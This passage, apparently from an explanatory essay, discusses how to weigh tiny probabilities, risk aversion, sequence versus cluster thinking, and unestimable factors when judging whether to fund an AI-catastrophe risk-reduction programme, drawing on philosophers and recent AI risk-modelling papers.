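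The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't defeat the case for protecting the far future. If everyone ignores their own negligible chance of preventing a catastrophe, nobody acts, even though together they had a good chance of preventing it. She has also argued that someone who ignores small probabilities can accept a series of trades that leaves them certainly worse off than when they started.

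Christian Tarsney has looked for a principled boundary that doesn't require choosing a number. He starts from stochastic dominance, a rule few people dispute, which says that one option is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. When a gamble and a safe option are compared on their own, one seldom dominates the other, because the safe option is more likely to reach low levels of value and the gamble is more likely to reach high ones. But the total value in the world also depends on many things the choice doesn't affect. Tarsney shows that when uncertainty about those things is wide enough, including that uncertainty in the comparison usually makes the option with the higher expected value dominant. This result doesn't hold when the higher expected value comes from a tiny probability of an extreme outcome,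 so people may refuse Pascal's mugger.

His boundary depends on the amount of background uncertainty, so it has no single fixed value. The example programme plausibly falls on the ordinary side, because it has a 1 in 16,700 chance of saving 8 billion people, and we are already uncertain about how many billions will live and how well. It also beats malaria nets without counting anyone in the distant future. It is more doubtful that an estimate falls on that side if it passes break-even only when it includes trillions of future lives.

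A common defence of expected value, that gains and losses average out over many bets, is weak here. A funder would need about 16,700 independent programmes like this one to expect to prevent a single catastrophe, and losses from extinction can't average out because it can happen only once.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas offer a better reason for taking small chances seriously. Suppose you are certain to save one life and can swap this for a 99 percent chance of saving ten, then for about a 98 percent chance of saving a hundred, and so on. Each swap multiplies the gain by ten and lowers the chance of success by 1 percent of its current value. Each seems worth making, but after about 970 swaps the chance is down to the programme's 0.00006. Stopping at any point means turning down an enormous gain to avoid a very slight drop in the chance of success, while never stopping means accepting gambles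 that almost always fail. The only other option is to say that each gamble is better than the one before it but the last is not better than the first. The argument shows that the alternatives to expected value also have unattractive consequences, though it doesn't prove that expected value is correct.

### Risk aversion

A different objection accepts small probabilities but gives more weight to bad outcomes. In the theory of the philosopher Lara Buchak, a gamble with two outcomes is worth

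worst outcome + r(p) × (best outcome − worst outcome),

where p is the chance of the best outcome and r is a function that expresses an attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which makes a coin toss for $100 worth $25 instead of $50.

For the example programme, the result depends on what the funder is cautious about. Suppose humanity's survival is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and the chance of survival is 90 percent. The programme raises that chance from 0.9 to 0.90006, so the square of the chance rises by about 0.00011. This is 80 percent more than the 0.00006 that an ordinary calculation gives, so a funder who wants to avoid a terrible outcome for the world should value the programme more.

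A funder who is cautious about wasting the grant would apply the same function to the lives the grant itself saves. The programme's 0.00006 probability then gets a weight of 0.00006², or 0.0000000036, which makes the programme worth about 87 times less than the nearly certain 2,500 lives from malaria nets. Both funders could call themselves risk-averse. Buchak has also argued that caution can be a good reason to divide donations among several charities instead of giving everything to the most promising one.

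Richard Pettigrew found a more troubling consequence when the future might be terrible. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 70 percent chance of a future worth 1 and a 30 percent chance of one worth −1, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 0.4. With r(p) = p², its risk-weighted value is −1 + 0.49 × 2, or −0.02, slightly worse than extinction. A cautious person would want to prevent extinction only if the chance of a good future exceeded about 71 percent, instead of 50. Pettigrew presents such results as a problem for people who combine risk aversion with certain moral views, and they give those people a reason to re-examine both.

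### Sequence and cluster thinking

The problems of tiny probabilities and risk aversion concern how to use a product we already trust. Karnofsky, who criticised flat discounts for weak evidence, also questioned whether a single chain of factors should determine a decision. In 2014 he contrasted sequence thinking with cluster thinking. Someone using sequence thinking builds a single chain of reasoning, makes a best guess at each link and accepts whatever follows. Someone using cluster thinking considers the decision from several perspectives, works out which choice each one favours and limits how much any of them can count. More uncertain perspectives get less weight, even if they imply that the stakes are huge.

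Raising D tenfold makes the example programme ten times as attractive in sequence thinking, but it may change nothing in cluster thinking, because the product already supported funding the programme and its influence was capped. A cluster thinker would also ask whether the research team had produced useful work before, what specialists with nothing to gain thought of the plan, and whether similar projects had succeeded. If the answers were mostly discouraging, the cluster thinker might not fund the programme even though the estimate is 96 times break-even.

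One argument for sequence thinking is that it makes reasoning visible. The Samotsvety member could correct the career estimate because the 0.75 percent had its own row in the calculation. Another is that sequence thinking lets large differences in scale affect the conclusion, whereas a vote among familiar perspectives tends to favour familiar projects. Karnofsky values sequence thinking for producing new ideas and discussing them with others.

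He prefers cluster thinking for making the final decision. A long chain can contain a very large error that nobody notices, and the options that look best in such a calculation are often the ones with the largest errors in their favour. He also cites forecasting research in which people who drew on many perspectives did better than those who relied on one big theory. But the weight given to each perspective is a matter of judgment. Someone who dislikes a conclusion can add a perspective that opposes it, much as an estimator can add a step to a chain. Several perspectives may also rest on the same evidence.

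A decision-maker can combine the two methods by treating the product as one of the perspectives. The product deserves more weight when the margin is large and does not depend on one doubtful factor, and less when a small change to a guess would reverse the answer.

### Factors nobody can estimate

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts, who expected the field to need many models rather than one. Analysts can become more confident in an answer that models with different assumptions share, and they can use disagreements to see which assumptions matter. To guide a decision, the models may only need to agree on how the options rank. For example, two models might differ greatly about the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks and still rank the same three safeguards in the same order.

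This approach replaces a factor that nobody can estimate with several guesses and checks whether the decision stays the same. Weather forecasters do much the same, but they can weight each model by its past accuracy, which nobody can do for catastrophes that have never happened. A group of models may also share a mistaken assumption. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models treat their parameters as independent, which is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling the dependence takes a lot of work, and the extra numbers may be so uncertain that they cancel the benefit.

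The workshop's participants also doubted that more detailed models would help while data are so poor, and warned that the added detail could give a false sense of accuracy. They suggested sensitivity analysis as a partial test of quality when there are no outcomes to compare with a model. They noted that models covering only some scenarios may give a lower limit on the risk. Such a model could help a funder choose between safeguards, but it would be a poor basis for declaring an AI system safe.

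*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) keeps a single estimate but makes it deliberately coarse. Its framework adapts methods from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors break a scenario into conditional steps, such as the chance that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that the misuse causes harm. They then place the likelihood in one of nine bands, from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 down to less than one in a trillion. For every scenario, they record their assumptions, the quality of the evidence and how sensitive the result is to the main assumptions.

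When nobody can estimate a factor precisely, giving a band avoids false precision. A band is enough for some decisions. The example programme's estimate is about 1 in 33,000 and its break-even value is about 1 in 3.2 million, so they would fall in different bands if each band covered a factor of ten. But multiplying bands quickly makes the result uninformative. If each of five factors could lie anywhere within a tenfold band, their product could lie anywhere within a 100,000-fold range.

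When assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, Wisakanto and colleagues keep the highest estimate. They also report the highest risk among several scenarios. This is sensible if the aim is to avoid overlooking a danger. But an expected value calculation should use means, so a funder who used these figures in one would overstate the benefit of reducing the risk.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) decline to give a probability of extinction. They object to multiplying the same factors, such as capability, autonomy and access, for every kind of AI risk. People could misuse a system that has almost no autonomy, for example, so a low value for autonomy would make the product misleadingly small. They instead describe each route to catastrophe separately and ask what evidence supports each transition along it. A factor that nobody can estimate then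 remains an open question. This approach helps in deciding what to study or which transition to block, but a funder can't use it to judge whether blocking that transition is worth 10 million dollars.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, goes further than the banding method by giving ignorance its own number. He uses the example of a die with one star, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. The evidence for rolling a star is 1/6, the evidence against it is 2/6, and the remaining 3/6 is ignorance. In his terms, Belief is the evidence for an outcome, here 1/6, and Plausibility is 1 minus the evidence against it, here 4/6. If we must give a probability, we might use only the three visible sides and say 1/3.

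Applied to AI, the same probability can describe very different states of knowledge.

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| An expert who claims full knowledge | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| An expert who claims almost none | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

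Lohn therefore wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He suggests that some disputes may be about ignorance. In one study, a group of sceptics put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 percent and a worried group put it at 25 percent. Both groups could mathematically have the same Belief and differ only on how much counts against a catastrophe and how much they don't know. The table's last column, however, depends on Lohn's convention of dividing the evidence for a catastrophe by all the evidence. Splitting the ignorance evenly instead would give the last expert a probability of almost 50 percent.

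Combining experts' estimates is harder. Suppose two experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance and their evidence is independent, their combined Belief is 32 percent. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4 percent, because both experts have supplied strong evidence that it won't happen. If they have merely read the same articles and judged them differently, logarithmic pooling gives about 17 percent. With no ignorance, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. Lohn acknowledges that the variety of rules, some with paradoxical results, is an important shortcoming. Lohn also acknowledges that people may be worse at judging Belief and Plausibility than at judging probabilities, because they have had more practice with probabilities.

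The method is most useful to a funder alongside a break-even value. Suppose that for factor C, whether the research applies, 0.05 of the evidence is in favour, 0.45 is against and the remaining 0.5 is ignorance. The probability is then the usual 0.1, the Belief is 0.05 and the Plausibility is 0.55. The example programme's benefit is 0.000015 using Belief for C and 0.000165 using Plausibility. Both are well above the break-even benefit of 0.00000031, so the funder can decide without settling how to treat the ignorance about C. The funder would need to settle it only if Belief fell below about 0.001, the break-even value for C.
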